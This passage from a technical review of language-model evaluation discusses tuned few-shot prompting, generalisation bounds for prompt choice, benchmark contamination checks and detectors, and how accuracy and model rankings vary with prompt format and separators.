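By this classification, the GPT-3 tests are tuned few-shot learning, because Brown and colleagues chose K, and sometimes the scoring rule, on development sets where they could. On SuperGLUE, though, they used 32 demonstrations throughout, because more would not reliably fit into the context window. For most datasets with a private test set, they reported development-set scores, since GPT-3 was often too large to run on the test server. If they used those scores to choose a prompt's phrasing, they tuned it on the same items they reported results for.

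Perez and colleagues propose that testers count every labelled example that influenced a decision. If a tester puts 32 demonstrations in the prompt and chooses its wording by accuracy on 1,000 other labelled items, the method uses 1,032 examples. A fair comparison is with a model fine-tuned on 1,032 examples, or with a longer prompt that contains all of them, since beating a model fine-tuned on 32 would show little.

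Developers can use a lot of labelled data even to get a zero-shot score. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, became known for its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, an image-classification dataset. Perez and colleagues found from the published code that CLIP's developers had tuned the prompts and label names on ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million images. The developers reported that tuning the prompts alone added 5% to accuracy.

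### Choosing a prompt with five examples

Perez and colleagues measured how much such tuning adds by testing models without it. They used the LAMA test of factual knowledge, which covers 41 relations, such as a person's place of birth. For each relation they had five solved examples and up to 16 prompt wordings, with an average of 12. They ran nine models with between 82 million and 175 billion weights, and counted an answer as right if the token the model ranked most probable among about 20,000 candidates was correct. They left out items that are easy to guess from the name, such as who created the Apple Watch.

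The tester's problem is to pick a good wording with nothing but those five examples. Cross-validation hides the answer to one example, puts the other four in the prompt and records how probable the model makes the hidden answer. It does this for each example in turn. The second method, minimum description length, goes through the examples in order and predicts each answer from only the examples before it. The first answer gets no demonstrations and the fifth gets four. The reasoning is that a prompt which makes the answers cheap to predict in sequence compresses them well, and that good compression goes with good generalisation. In symbols, the tester picks the wording with the lowest value of

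CV = −(1/5) Σ log p(yk | xk, the other four examples)

or

MDL = −(1/5) Σ log p(yk | xk, examples 1 to k − 1).

Because order affects the answers, Perez and colleagues averaged both quantities over all 120 orders of the five examples.

Both methods beat a random choice of wording, but not by much. The wordings they picked scored 5 to 7 points below the best one on average, and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average wording and the best. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick.

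Choosing a prompt's wording by cross-validation was also unreliable. For models with up to 6.7 billion weights, it beat the average wording only about 56% of the time, and in about 27% of cases it lowered accuracy by around 13%. The worst cases were worse for larger models. Results did not consistently improve with up to 40 examples, more computation or a penalty for wordings with erratic results.

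The gap looks larger than it should because Perez and colleagues measured each wording on 120 test items and used those same accuracies to identify the best one. If a wording's true accuracy is 25%, chance alone moves its measured accuracy by about 4 points in either direction. The top score among 12 wordings is therefore partly luck, and a tester who chose a wording on one set of items and reported its accuracy on another would gain less. Luck matters less if the wordings all succeed and fail on the same items, which is likely to some extent. Luck also cannot explain why the two selection methods so often did worse than average.

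The pattern held on three SuperGLUE tasks, RTE, WiC and CB (which asks whether a speaker is committed to a claim), although there were only three or four prompts to choose from. On CB, cross-validation had a 20% chance of lowering the largest GPT-3's accuracy by 15%.

Few-shot fine-tuning has the same weakness. ADAPET, a fine-tuning method that led the few-shot results on SuperGLUE in 2021, uses 32 training examples per task. Its developers used validation data to choose when to stop training and how many words to mask in an auxiliary task. With the best of 16 combinations of these settings, ADAPET averaged 77.2. With combinations chosen by cross-validation on the 32 examples, it averaged 73.0, slightly below the 73.9 of an average combination. GPT-3 scored 73.2 on the same validation data, so the gain from tuning was about as large as ADAPET's published lead over GPT-3.

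### How little a choice of prompt can overfit

There is a good reply on behalf of prompting. Picking one of 12 wordings passes at most 3.6 bits of information from the held-out items into the test set-up, whereas training can adjust billions of weights. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, start from a standard theorem that makes this exact. Suppose a tester compares M prompts on n labelled items. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the prompts satisfies

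true error ≤ observed error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The last term limits how far the observed error can flatter a prompt. With δ = 0.05, it takes these values:

| Prompts compared (M) | Labelled items (n) | Last term, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 74 |
| 12 | 120 | 15 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 9 |

The number of prompts affects the bound only through its logarithm, so a tester with 1,000 items can compare a million prompts and still limit the error to 9 points. With five items, the theorem guarantees almost nothing even for 12 prompts, which fits the results on LAMA. If fine-tuning can choose among all settings of 175 billion weights, at 16 bits each, ln M is about 1.9 trillion and the bound is far above 100% for any dataset in use. This does not prove that fine-tuning overfits, since the theorem gives only an upper limit, but it means the theorem cannot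 rule overfitting out.

The theorem assumes that the tester fixed the M prompts before looking at the items. A tester who reads the model's mistakes and writes a new prompt in response has to count every prompt this process might have produced. To deal with this, Akinwande and colleagues use a language model to give each possible prompt a probability in advance, which makes the guarantee much tighter for natural phrasings than for strange ones. For a CLIP classifier on ImageNet, they guaranteed an error of at most 32%, within 6 points of the actual error. Earlier guarantees of this kind, for networks with trained weights and without held-out data, allowed an error of 93% or more. Their experiments concern image classifiers with plenty of data, and few-shot tests of language models often have much less.

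Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, found that this approach guarantees nothing with fewer than about 1,000 items. They tightened it by starting from a better guess about which prompts are likely, and tested it on a hate-speech dataset with Gemini 2.0 Flash. An automatic search for the most accurate prompt produced a long definition of hate speech, with 8.7% errors on the items used in the search and 14.1% on new ones. The plain question "Does this input contain hate speech?" had 14.5% errors on the new items, so the search barely improved accuracy on them. When the search also penalised unlikely prompts, it chose "Is this hate speech?", with 13.1% errors on the search items and 11.2% on new ones. This is one small dataset and a handful of prompts, but it shows that a prompt can overfit even when the model's weights are frozen.

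When a prompt is tuned on 1,000 held-out items and scored on a separate test set, overfitting doesn't inflate the score, which is a fair estimate of how well the model does with that prompt. But calling the result 32-shot understates the labelled data used, because someone with only 32 labelled examples could not have found the prompt. A tuned prompt is useful for measuring what a model can do at its best, but misleading for measuring how few examples it needs. It also favours whichever model the tester tuned it for.

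Schick and Schütze (2021) responded to Perez and colleagues in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* with a method that avoids having to choose a single prompt. The method, PET, fine-tunes one model for each of several prompts, uses these models to label 1,000 unlabelled texts, and trains a final classifier on those texts. With 10 or 100 labelled examples and 23 hand-written prompts per task, the final classifier consistently beat the best single prompt. Four prompts did nearly as well as all 23, and performance hardly fell when more than half of the prompts were random noise. On RAFT, a set of 11 practical tasks with no labelled development data, PET came close to non-expert humans on 7 tasks.

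PET updates a model's weights, so this does not vindicate few-shot prompting as Brown and colleagues practised it, with the weights fixed. Schick and Schütze also worked out their recommended settings on three other datasets before turning to RAFT, and Perez and colleagues would class that as multi-distribution learning. Still, Schick and Schütze's advice to combine several prompts applies to frozen models too, since a tester can average the predictions from several prompts without labelled data.

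### How OpenAI checked GPT-3 for contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data. Freezing the model during the test does not undo the weight updates those items caused in training. Brown and colleagues expected this problem with GPT-3 because more than half of its training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and people post test questions on the web.

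OpenAI first tried to remove the test items from GPT-3's training data before training. Its software searched the text for any run of 13 words that also appeared in a development or test set, ignoring case and punctuation. It cut out each match along with the surrounding 200 characters, discarded pieces shorter than 200 characters, and deleted documents that fell into more than 10 pieces. It ignored runs that occurred in more than 10 documents, since most of these were legal boilerplate and common phrases.

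A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. By the time they discovered it, Brown and colleagues had trained GPT-3 and could not afford to train it again, so they measured the damage instead:

1. For each dataset, they set a match length of between 8 and 13 words, depending on how long its items were. PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, got 8 words and the original Winograd set got 9. Word puzzles got shorter lengths.
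2. They flagged every item that shared a run of that length with any training document.
3. They computed GPT-3's score on the unflagged, or clean, items and compared it with the score on all items.

More than half of the items were flagged in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores barely changed when only the clean items were counted. The table shows some of the exceptions, with accuracy for PIQA, Winograd, the anagrams and OpenBookQA, and F1 for the other two.

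| Dataset | Flagged items | Score, all items | Score, flagged items | Score, clean items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 526 of 1,838 | 82.3 | 89.9 | 79.3 |
| Winograd (pronouns) | 164 of 273 | 88.6 | 90.2 | 86.2 |
| One set of anagrams | 705 of 10,000 | 40.2 | 76.2 | 37.4 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 8,898 of 9,536 | 36.5 | 37.0 | 29.5 |
| QuAC (reading a dialogue) | 7,315 of 7,353 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 54.1 |
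| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 31 of 500 | 65.4 | 58.1 | 65.9 |

In PIQA, 29% of items were flagged, and GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean ones. For Winograd, the main text of the GPT-3 paper gives 45% flagged and a score 2.6% lower on the clean items, although the counts in its appendix come to 60% flagged. Brown and colleagues read the matches and confirmed that 132 Winograd items were in the training text, in a different format from the test. They marked the PIQA and Winograd results with an asterisk. They dropped four Wikipedia-based language-modelling tests and the Children's Book Test because almost all of their text was in the training data.

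The fall from the full score to the clean score can hide a large difference between the two groups of items. If f is the share of flagged items, then

score on all − score on clean = f × (score on flagged − score on clean).

GPT-3 scored 10.6 points higher on the PIQA items flagged as possibly seen in training than on the rest, and with this many items chance is a very unlikely explanation. Since 29% of the items were flagged, its overall score was about 3 points higher than its score on the unflagged items. On Winograd the difference was 4 points, which chance could easily produce with only 273 items.

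### Why clean items can be harder or easier

A difference between flagged and clean items is evidence of memorisation only if the two groups are equally difficult. Many of the flagged anagrams, for example, were trivial, like "kayak", which reads the same backwards, so removing them made the test harder. More than 90% of the data in DROP and QuAC was flagged, which left few clean items. QuAC had 38, and GPT-3 did better on those than on the rest.

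Brown and colleagues suspected the same of PIQA. Its creators released it after OpenAI had assembled the training data, and they kept the labels hidden, but its crowdworkers had copied from web pages in that data. The copied items may be easier. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar fall on the clean items. This supports the explanation, though Brown and colleagues say they could not prove it.

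*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) gives a more general reason to expect leaked and clean items to differ in difficulty. Easy items are more likely to appear word for word on the web, while specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and share them less widely. If so, removing the leaked items leaves a harder test, and the fall in score exaggerates the effect of memorisation. If the clean items are easier, the comparison can instead hide memorisation, which Brown and colleagues thought possible but unlikely because so many scores hardly moved.

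The check mostly supports the SuperGLUE comparison with BERT-Large. On all eight tasks, the score on clean items was within about two points of the score on the full set, and on three tasks it was higher.

Word matching also flags harmless items. In every match they inspected from three reading-comprehension datasets, Brown and colleagues found that the training text contained the source passage but not the questions and answers. Training on the passage helps a model little, because the prompt contains the passage anyway. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) nevertheless cites the 90% figure from the GPT-3 evaluation as a sign of how widespread contamination is.

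The method also misses a lot because, as *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out, paraphrases, translations and written-up solutions can carry a test question into the training text without a long run of matching words. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, reports experiments in which training on masked or noisy versions of test examples raised scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same domain. PIQA is an example of what *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls derivative contamination, in which a test's source material leaks but the test itself does not. Keeping such a test secret does not help, because it is already contaminated when its makers finish it.

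### Using demonstrations to detect contamination

Word matching requires the training text, which most companies no longer publish. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, use few-shot prompting itself as the detector. An example from an unfamiliar dataset usually makes another item from it easier to predict. If the dataset was in the training data, the example adds little and can disturb what the model has memorised, so the item often becomes less probable. For each item x, their method, CoDeC, computes

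Δ(x) = log p(x | another item from the dataset) − log p(x),

averaged over the tokens of x. The contamination score is the share of items for which Δ is negative.

They tested CoDeC on 13 models with public training data, comparing datasets known to be in that data with datasets published later. The scores separated the two groups with an AUC of 99.9%, against 89.6% for the best of three older methods. Fine-tuning a model on a dataset pushed its score above 90%. They then applied CoDeC to more than 40 recent models and common benchmarks. Most scores were well below the level that suggests direct training on the test, though some models scored unusually high on particular benchmarks. The largest models generally had very low scores.

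A high CoDeC score does not prove that a model was trained on the test items. Fine-tuning on some MMLU questions also raised the score for MMLU questions that the model had not been trained on, so CoDeC detects familiarity with a kind of data rather than with particular items. Some datasets that were certainly new to the model scored as high as 60%, either because they resembled the training data or because their items had little in common with each other. Zawalski and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

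The CoDeC result seems to conflict with an earlier one. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) cites a 2024 study that found a very strong correlation between performance and memorisation in cases where few-shot prompting beat zero-shot prompting. If demonstrations disturb memorised text, they should help less on contaminated tests. The two findings may be compatible, because CoDeC measures how probable the whole item is, while a test score depends only on the answer. A demonstration could make the wording of a memorised question less predictable and still help the model produce its answer.

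Test items seen in training are hardest to detect in leading models, where detection matters most. Many companies hide the probabilities that CoDeC needs, so *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that checks only whether the model's top guess for the next token is right, with and without related documents in its context. On 11 base models with known training data, this version separated old from new datasets almost as well as CoDeC did. It was unreliable on two Claude models, which nearly always replied as assistants instead of continuing the text. On Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, benchmarks expected to be in the training data scored about the same as datasets from 2026. Lau and colleagues think that leading models predict ordinary text so well that extra context rarely changes their top guess.

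*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no detection method is consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training. A low contamination score for a leading model is therefore weak evidence that contamination did not affect its test scores.

### Leaks in a recent base model

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, with their reference solutions, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, with their answers, had leaked into ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a recent base model. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, a comparable model, the figures were 9% and 0%. OpenBookQA was one of the GPT-3 tests, and Brown and colleagues had flagged only 6% of it. These leaks matter for few-shot testing because base models are the kind that researchers most often test with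 demonstrations. A few-shot score on OpenBookQA would be very weak evidence of the ERNIE model's knowledge of science.

The same work proposes an "Anti-Hack score", which marks every leaked item as wrong but still counts it in the total. If flagged items are treated as leaked, GPT-3 would score 56.6% on PIQA by this measure, compared with 79.3% on the clean items and 82.3% overall. This score is only a lower bound on ability, because the model might have answered many leaked items correctly without having seen them. With 85% of OpenBookQA leaked, no model could score above 15%, which is less than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The clean-item score is a better estimate of ability, as long as enough clean items remain and they are about as hard as the rest.

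### Tests built from new items

A tester can also use items that did not exist when the developers collected the training text. *Beyond the Black Box* describes tests on competition problems published after a model's training data ends. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in several languages, keeps its items private and publishes only examples that are not part of the test, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce the results.

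*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* notes that people quickly copy new tests into code repositories, forums and other datasets, where later training runs pick them up. A new item can also differ from the training data only in its details, which *Benchmark Contamination* calls distributional contamination. That paper recommends that testers decide in advance on changes that leave the task intact, such as new names or numbers, and report scores on both the original and the altered items. Tasks with invented rules offer stronger protection, since no earlier text can contain them.

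Fresh tests are often small, so choosing a prompt on them can inflate the score. Lau and colleagues, for example, used a set of 25 problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, as a control. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, chance alone moves its score on 25 items by about 10 points in either direction. Picking the best of 12 prompts on those items could inflate the score by up to 33 points, according to the theorem that Akinwande and colleagues use. The tester would do better to choose the prompt on older problems of the same kind and run the new ones once.

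## How much the score depends on prompt format

Choosing one prompt in advance avoids tuning it on the test items, but the score may still depend on which prompt was chosen. Prompt format covers the features that don't affect a prompt's meaning, such as separators, spacing and capital letters. If two formats with the same meaning give very different scores, each score describes the model together with one prompt, not the model alone. Fine-tuning should mostly avoid this problem because the model trains on the format that the test uses. Few-shot testing can therefore add error from format sensitivity while it removes the error that Brown and colleagues objected to.

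### Sampling formats with the same meaning

To measure this, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates formats. In the grammar, a field has a name such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. A spacing string joins one field to the next. The rules can change the separators, the spacing, the capitals and the numbering of answer options, but never the words. These two formats count as equivalent:

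```
Passage: ... || Answer: ...

PASSAGE - ...
ANSWER - ...
```

The tested formats used separators and spacing typical of prompts that people write, without unnatural combinations. If the answer options changed from A and B to I and II, the software changed the instruction to match. Each task kept the same demonstrations in the same order across formats, so label and order effects cannot explain the score differences between formats.

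A model's spread on a task is its highest accuracy minus its lowest over a set of formats p1 to pn:

spread = max accuracy(pi) − min accuracy(pi).

Running every format on every test item is expensive, so Sclar and colleagues built FormatSpread, which spends most of its effort on the formats that might be the best or the worst:

1. It draws a random sample of formats equivalent to the task's original one.
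2. For each format it keeps a probability distribution over possible accuracies, Beta(α + right answers, β + wrong answers). The starting values α and β reflect the accuracy of the original format.
3. In each round it draws one number from every distribution and picks the format with the highest draw. It runs that format on a small batch of new items and updates the format's distribution. This procedure is known as Thompson sampling.
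4. After half the budget it looks for the worst format in the same way, picking the lowest draw and keeping the results so far.

Testing all 320 formats on a task with 2,500 test items would take 800,000 evaluations. FormatSpread came within 2 points of the true spread using 5% of those evaluations.

Sclar and colleagues first tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five demonstrations. The median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every Llama-2 setting, and it reached 76 points on one task with the 13-billion-weight Llama-2. Large spreads remained with five demonstrations, in larger models, and after instruction tuning. GPT-3 beat BERT-Large on SuperGLUE by 2.8 points, much less than the median spread, although averaging over eight tasks would cancel some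 of the effect of lucky or unlucky formats.

The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, so it grows with the number of formats tried. Going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. A spread is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the number of formats. Typical spreads are much smaller than the largest ones. With 320 formats and one demonstration, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. GPT-3.5, which had to write its answers, had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2.

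Very small changes to a prompt's format can greatly change accuracy. One task asks which of four kinds of stereotype a passage concerns. Deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% when the software ranked the answers by probability. In the researchers' examples with generated answers, the same change lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 33.2%. Which format works better can therefore depend on the scoring rule.

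### Formats that suit one model and not another

A format that works better for one model often works worse for another, so testers can't count on finding the best formats once and using them for every model. Sclar and colleagues compared pairs of formats to see whether the one that did worse with one model also did worse with another. It did in 57% of pairs for the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2, 56% for the smaller Llama-2 and Falcon-7B, and 61% for Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version. Chance agreement would be 50%.

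Changing the format can change which model scores higher. When the 13-billion and 70-billion Llama-2 models differed by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% probability that the lead would reverse by at least 2 points under another. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. A significance test on one format shows that the lead would probably hold on new test items, but not that it would hold under a different format.

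A tester cannot easily improve a format step by step. Sclar and colleagues made chains of three formats, each one small change away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did so in about 33% of chains, which is what a random order would give.

Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, extended the comparison to 21 models with up to 70 billion weights and four classification datasets. Their templates varied more than Sclar's formats because they also changed the wording around the answer, for example from "sentiment: positive" to "It was positive." They ranked 30 templates for each model and compared the ten best across models. Few pairs of models shared seven or more of their ten best templates, even within one family, where models share training data and design. Two random sets of ten would share three or four on average.

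The best templates also changed with the number of demonstrations and the method of getting the answer from the model. This undermines some comparisons between few-shot methods, because a published gain of a few points can come from a lucky template instead of a better method. Voronov and colleagues retested two published ways of choosing better demonstrations, each originally evaluated on a single template. Over ten random templates, one usually raised average accuracy, but accuracy still varied widely between templates. The other gave more consistent results, but they were worse than those from randomly chosen demonstrations.

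One explanation for such sensitivity concerns what happens inside the model. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared the internal vectors h0 and h1 that a model computes for two prompts with the same meaning. For a small difference between the vectors, the change in the log-probability of an answer y is at most about

|log P(y | h1) − log P(y | h0)| ≤ (length of the gradient at h0) × (length of h1 − h0),

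where the gradient measures how steeply the log-probability changes with h. In a 3-billion-weight Llama model, the distance between the vectors grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last, so nothing forced the two answers to agree. A large upper limit does not prove a large difference, and a distance of 70 strains an approximation meant for small ones. Two other results are more direct. Forcing the distance to zero at one layer made the model less sensitive, and across 12 templates and 500 questions per dataset, the template typically moved the model's raw output scores more than the question did. The models were small, with at most 4 billion weights.

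### One character between the examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character separating the demonstrations. They tried 30 separators (the newline and 29 punctuation marks and symbols) on four open instruction-tuned models, using MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning). They put the demonstrations and the question in a single user message, as someone might when typing into a chat window.

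On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy varied by 18.3 points, from 33.7% with "&" to 52.0% with a newline. Gemma-2-9B's varied by 29.4 points. Qwen2.5-7B's varied by 23.5 points in the summary and 25.0 in the complete results, where its accuracy with the dollar sign was 40.05%. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so chance variation in the questions cannot explain gaps this large.

Llama-3.1-70B scored higher than the smaller Llama model, but its scores did not consistently vary less across prompt formats. Its spread was a little smaller on MMLU (16.1 points) and on ARC-Challenge (2.6 against 5.8), but larger on CommonsenseQA (40.0 against 29.1). The spread also depended heavily on the test. Qwen's, for example, was 1.8 points on ARC-Challenge and 5.1 on CommonsenseQA.

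Few testers would separate examples with a closing bracket, and some separators may change an example's meaning. The question mark in "Answer: B?" casts doubt on the answer, and it was the worst separator for Gemma on all three tests. Without it, Gemma's MMLU spread would still be 25.4 points. Using the conventional newline would avoid the worst scores, but Qwen got 52.5% with a newline and 65.0% with an exclamation mark.

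Su and colleagues conclude that the separator alone can put any model in the lead, but their full MMLU results support a weaker claim. When the three smaller models all use the same separator, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 separators and Gemma leads with the other five, including the newline. Llama-3.1-8B never leads, so a tester could put it first only by giving the models different separators.

The separator matters most when a model has to look something up in the examples. When Llama-3.1-8B had to find one entry in a small dictionary in the prompt, its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The correct entry's estimated influence on the output was about 25% higher with a newline than with a space. On a task of sorting bank customers' questions, with meaningless codes as labels, the same model got between 20% and 80% depending on whether a space or a newline separated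 the examples. Both tasks depend on the demonstrations, so a bad separator can hide the ability that few-shot testing is meant to measure.

### Wrong answers and unreadable answers

Part of this sensitivity may come from how answers are extracted, because some formats lead a model to reply in a form that the extraction rule misses.

In the experiments by Su and colleagues, GPT-4o had the widest range of scores on MMLU, from 32.97% with a question mark to 78.59% with "@". Its scores are also the most likely to have been affected by how answers were extracted. OpenAI's interface did not provide the log-probabilities, so the researchers had to score generated text. The standard extraction rule failed, so they wrote one that looked for a letter at the start of the reply or after words such as "the correct answer is". They did not count the replies from which the rule extracted nothing.

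The 45.6-point spread seems to be a poor summary of the scores. GPT-4o scored between 61.0% and 78.6% with 28 of the 30 separators, and lower only with the colon (48.9%) and the question mark. Without those two, the spread is 17.6 points, close to the figures for the Llama models on MMLU. Unreadable replies could account for some of this remaining spread too, but it's impossible to tell how much without counts of them.

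Extraction cannot explain the results for the open models, because there the software compared the probabilities of the listed options and had no text to interpret. Nor can it explain the median spread of 7.5 points that Sclar and colleagues found by ranking the options. When they made the Llama-2 and Falcon models write their answers instead, the median rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Across all tasks and formats, accuracy correlated with the share of replies that matched any valid option, with coefficients from 0.64 to 0.96. Hard tasks may lower both figures, so the correlations may overstate the effect of format. Still, it seems likely that unreadable or invalid answers cause a good part of the spread when models write freely, and that a smaller but substantial part remains without them.

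Testers can report accuracy separately from parseability, the share of replies that the software can read. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) defines a range for each. Across its 140,000 answers, generated by four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks, the models differed sharply in how much the requested output format affected them.

### Newer models

Recent open models' scores still depend on the test set-up. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 instruction-tuned models on the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 set-ups that an evaluator could reasonably choose, varying the order of the options, the prompt format and the scoring method. The prompts contained no demonstrations, so the results don't cover the formatting of examples.

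Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights scored between 31% and 89% across the 26 set-ups, and only about 4% of the questions got a right answer under all of them. Gemma came first whenever the options were labelled with letters in a plain list, whatever their order. When digits replaced the letters and the rest of the prompt stayed the same, Qwen3 with 14 billion weights came first in all six orders. Four of the 12 models came first under at least one set-up, but two of them did so only once, one by a single question and the other by three.

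Much of the width of these ranges comes from two set-ups that scored whole answers by their likelihood. Someone who thinks this is the wrong way to test a chat model would leave them out and find a smaller effect. Parupudi also did not separate wrong answers from unreadable ones, so a model that replied with a letter when the options had digits would have lost the point. The reversal between letters and digits therefore shows that the ranking depends on the set-up, but not that either model's knowledge changed.

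Other results show smaller effects. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with generic and more specific versions of its prompts. The median model's overall score changed by 0.034 between versions, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Some models still moved by as many as seven places in the ranking, because scores in the middle were almost the same. Changing the format can therefore easily reorder models with similar scores, but it rarely reverses a large gap.

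*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern after comparing several prompting methods on six models. Using the best method for each model raised average accuracy by 6% and changed the ranking on five of seven benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 Mini stayed first overall, but its lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet shrank.

### Three meanings of "ability"

A model's few-shot ability can mean at least three things: its score under one fixed format, its average over many formats, or its score under the best format. Suppose two invented models take the same test in the same three formats, with these scores:

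| | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Average | Best | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 62 | 55 | 62.3 | 70 | 15 |
| Model B | 66 | 65 | 64 | 65.0 | 66 | 2 |

Model A scores higher when each model is tested with its best format, and model B scores higher on average across formats. If the tester uses one fixed format, A wins with format 1 and B wins with any other. These three comparisons differ because they measure different things, not because of measurement error.

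A score from one fixed format is useful when the tester already knows which prompt matters. Sclar and colleagues accept such a score for someone building a product around one prompt, who does not need to know how the model would do with others. It is also useful for comparing a model with its earlier versions, if the tester remembers that training can change which formats suit the model. It is a weak basis for ranking unrelated models, because the choice of format can unintentionally favour one of them.

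The average describes what people can expect if they write a sensible prompt and do not tune it. It is usually the fairest basis for general comparisons between models, but it depends on which formats are included and how they are weighted. If 80% of users wrote prompts in format 1 and 10% in each of the others, model A would average 67.7 and model B 65.7, putting A ahead again. Averages over Su's 30 separators weight a bracket and a newline equally, which does not match how people write. The average also hides bad cases. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the lower end of the range for tasks with social consequences, such as classifying stereotypes, because an ordinary user may choose a format that performs badly.

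The best-format score comes closest to what a model can do at all, so it suits a researcher who wants to know whether a low score reflects a missing ability or an unhelpful prompt. For example, only a search over many formats could have shown which of these explained GPT-3's 49.4% on WiC. The search takes a lot of compute and, like any prompt tuning, needs labelled data separate from the test. The score also tends to rise with the number of formats tried, so a comparison between two models is fair only if both get the same search.

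Brown and colleagues' argument concerns ability at the underlying task, which does not include a particular separator, so it requires an average score across formats or something like it. A score under one format can overstate or understate that ability. A best-format score shares some of the fault they saw in fine-tuning, because it depends on labelled data used to adapt the test to the model.

### Remedies and their limits

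The simplest remedy is a shared template, which makes results easier to reproduce and stops testers from quietly choosing the prompt that favors their own model. But a template that one developer tuned will underrate other models, as Voronov and colleagues point out. If every developer chooses a template instead, a developer can distort a leaderboard just by reporting the prompt that worked best. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, and found that giving one model its best prompt while leaving the others on their defaults changed the ranking noticeably.

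Reporting the spread across formats shows how uncertain a model's score is. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports the original accuracy along with the worst and best over reworded versions of each problem. Measuring the spread can be cheap, since FormatSpread tested GPT-3.5 on 320 formats for less than $10 per task. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A spread alone does not rank models, however. Model A's range of 55 to 70 contains all of model B's, and only the separate scores show that B does better in two of the three formats.

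Testers can also average over templates for each item. Voronov and colleagues proposed Template Ensembles, which run the model on the same item in several templates, average the probabilities it gives to each label, and take the label with the highest average. With two demonstrations, Falcon-40B averaged 79% on film reviews with a single template, with a standard deviation of 17 points, and 93% with ensembles of five templates, with a standard deviation of 1 point. An ensemble of five takes five times as many runs, and few users would build one. The method is therefore good for comparing other methods without the results depending on the choice of template, but its score is a poor estimate of what one ordinary prompt would give.

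Su and colleagues tried a simpler fix: adding a line at the start of the prompt that names the separator. This raised the average score across separators by 1.5 to 27.9 points for every model and test they tried. Higher averages do not guarantee smaller spreads, though they describe the line as improving robustness. The table gives the spread on each test before and after they added the line, calculated from their full results. Gemma is missing because its chat format had no place for the line.

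| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 → 17.5 | 5.8 → 6.4 | 29.1 → 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 → 16.5 | 2.6 → 1.7 | 40.0 → 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.0 → 15.7 | 1.8 → 6.2 | 5.1 → 2.1 |

Adding a line that names the separator shrank the spread in accuracy across separators in five cases and widened it in four. On CommonsenseQA, the line made the smaller Llama much more accurate with most separators but hardly helped with a few, such as the underscore. Naming the separator is worth doing because it removes some guesswork from the prompt, but the tester still has to measure the spread.

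Su and colleagues also advised using a newline or an exclamation mark, which did well with the open models. But GPT-4o scored 67.1% with the newline, slightly below its average, and 61.0% with the exclamation mark, its third-worst score. A recommended format has the same weakness as a shared template, because it is based on results from particular models.

Developers could also train models to be less sensitive to prompt format, though ordinary instruction tuning does not seem to be enough. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that it raises average performance but leaves most of the sensitivity in place. Su and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Llama model on instruction data with randomly varied separators and found no consistent benefit over the same training with a newline as the separator. But after either kind of training, the model's scores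 on each test stayed within 2.3 points across all 30 separators, so the comparison could hardly have shown a benefit.

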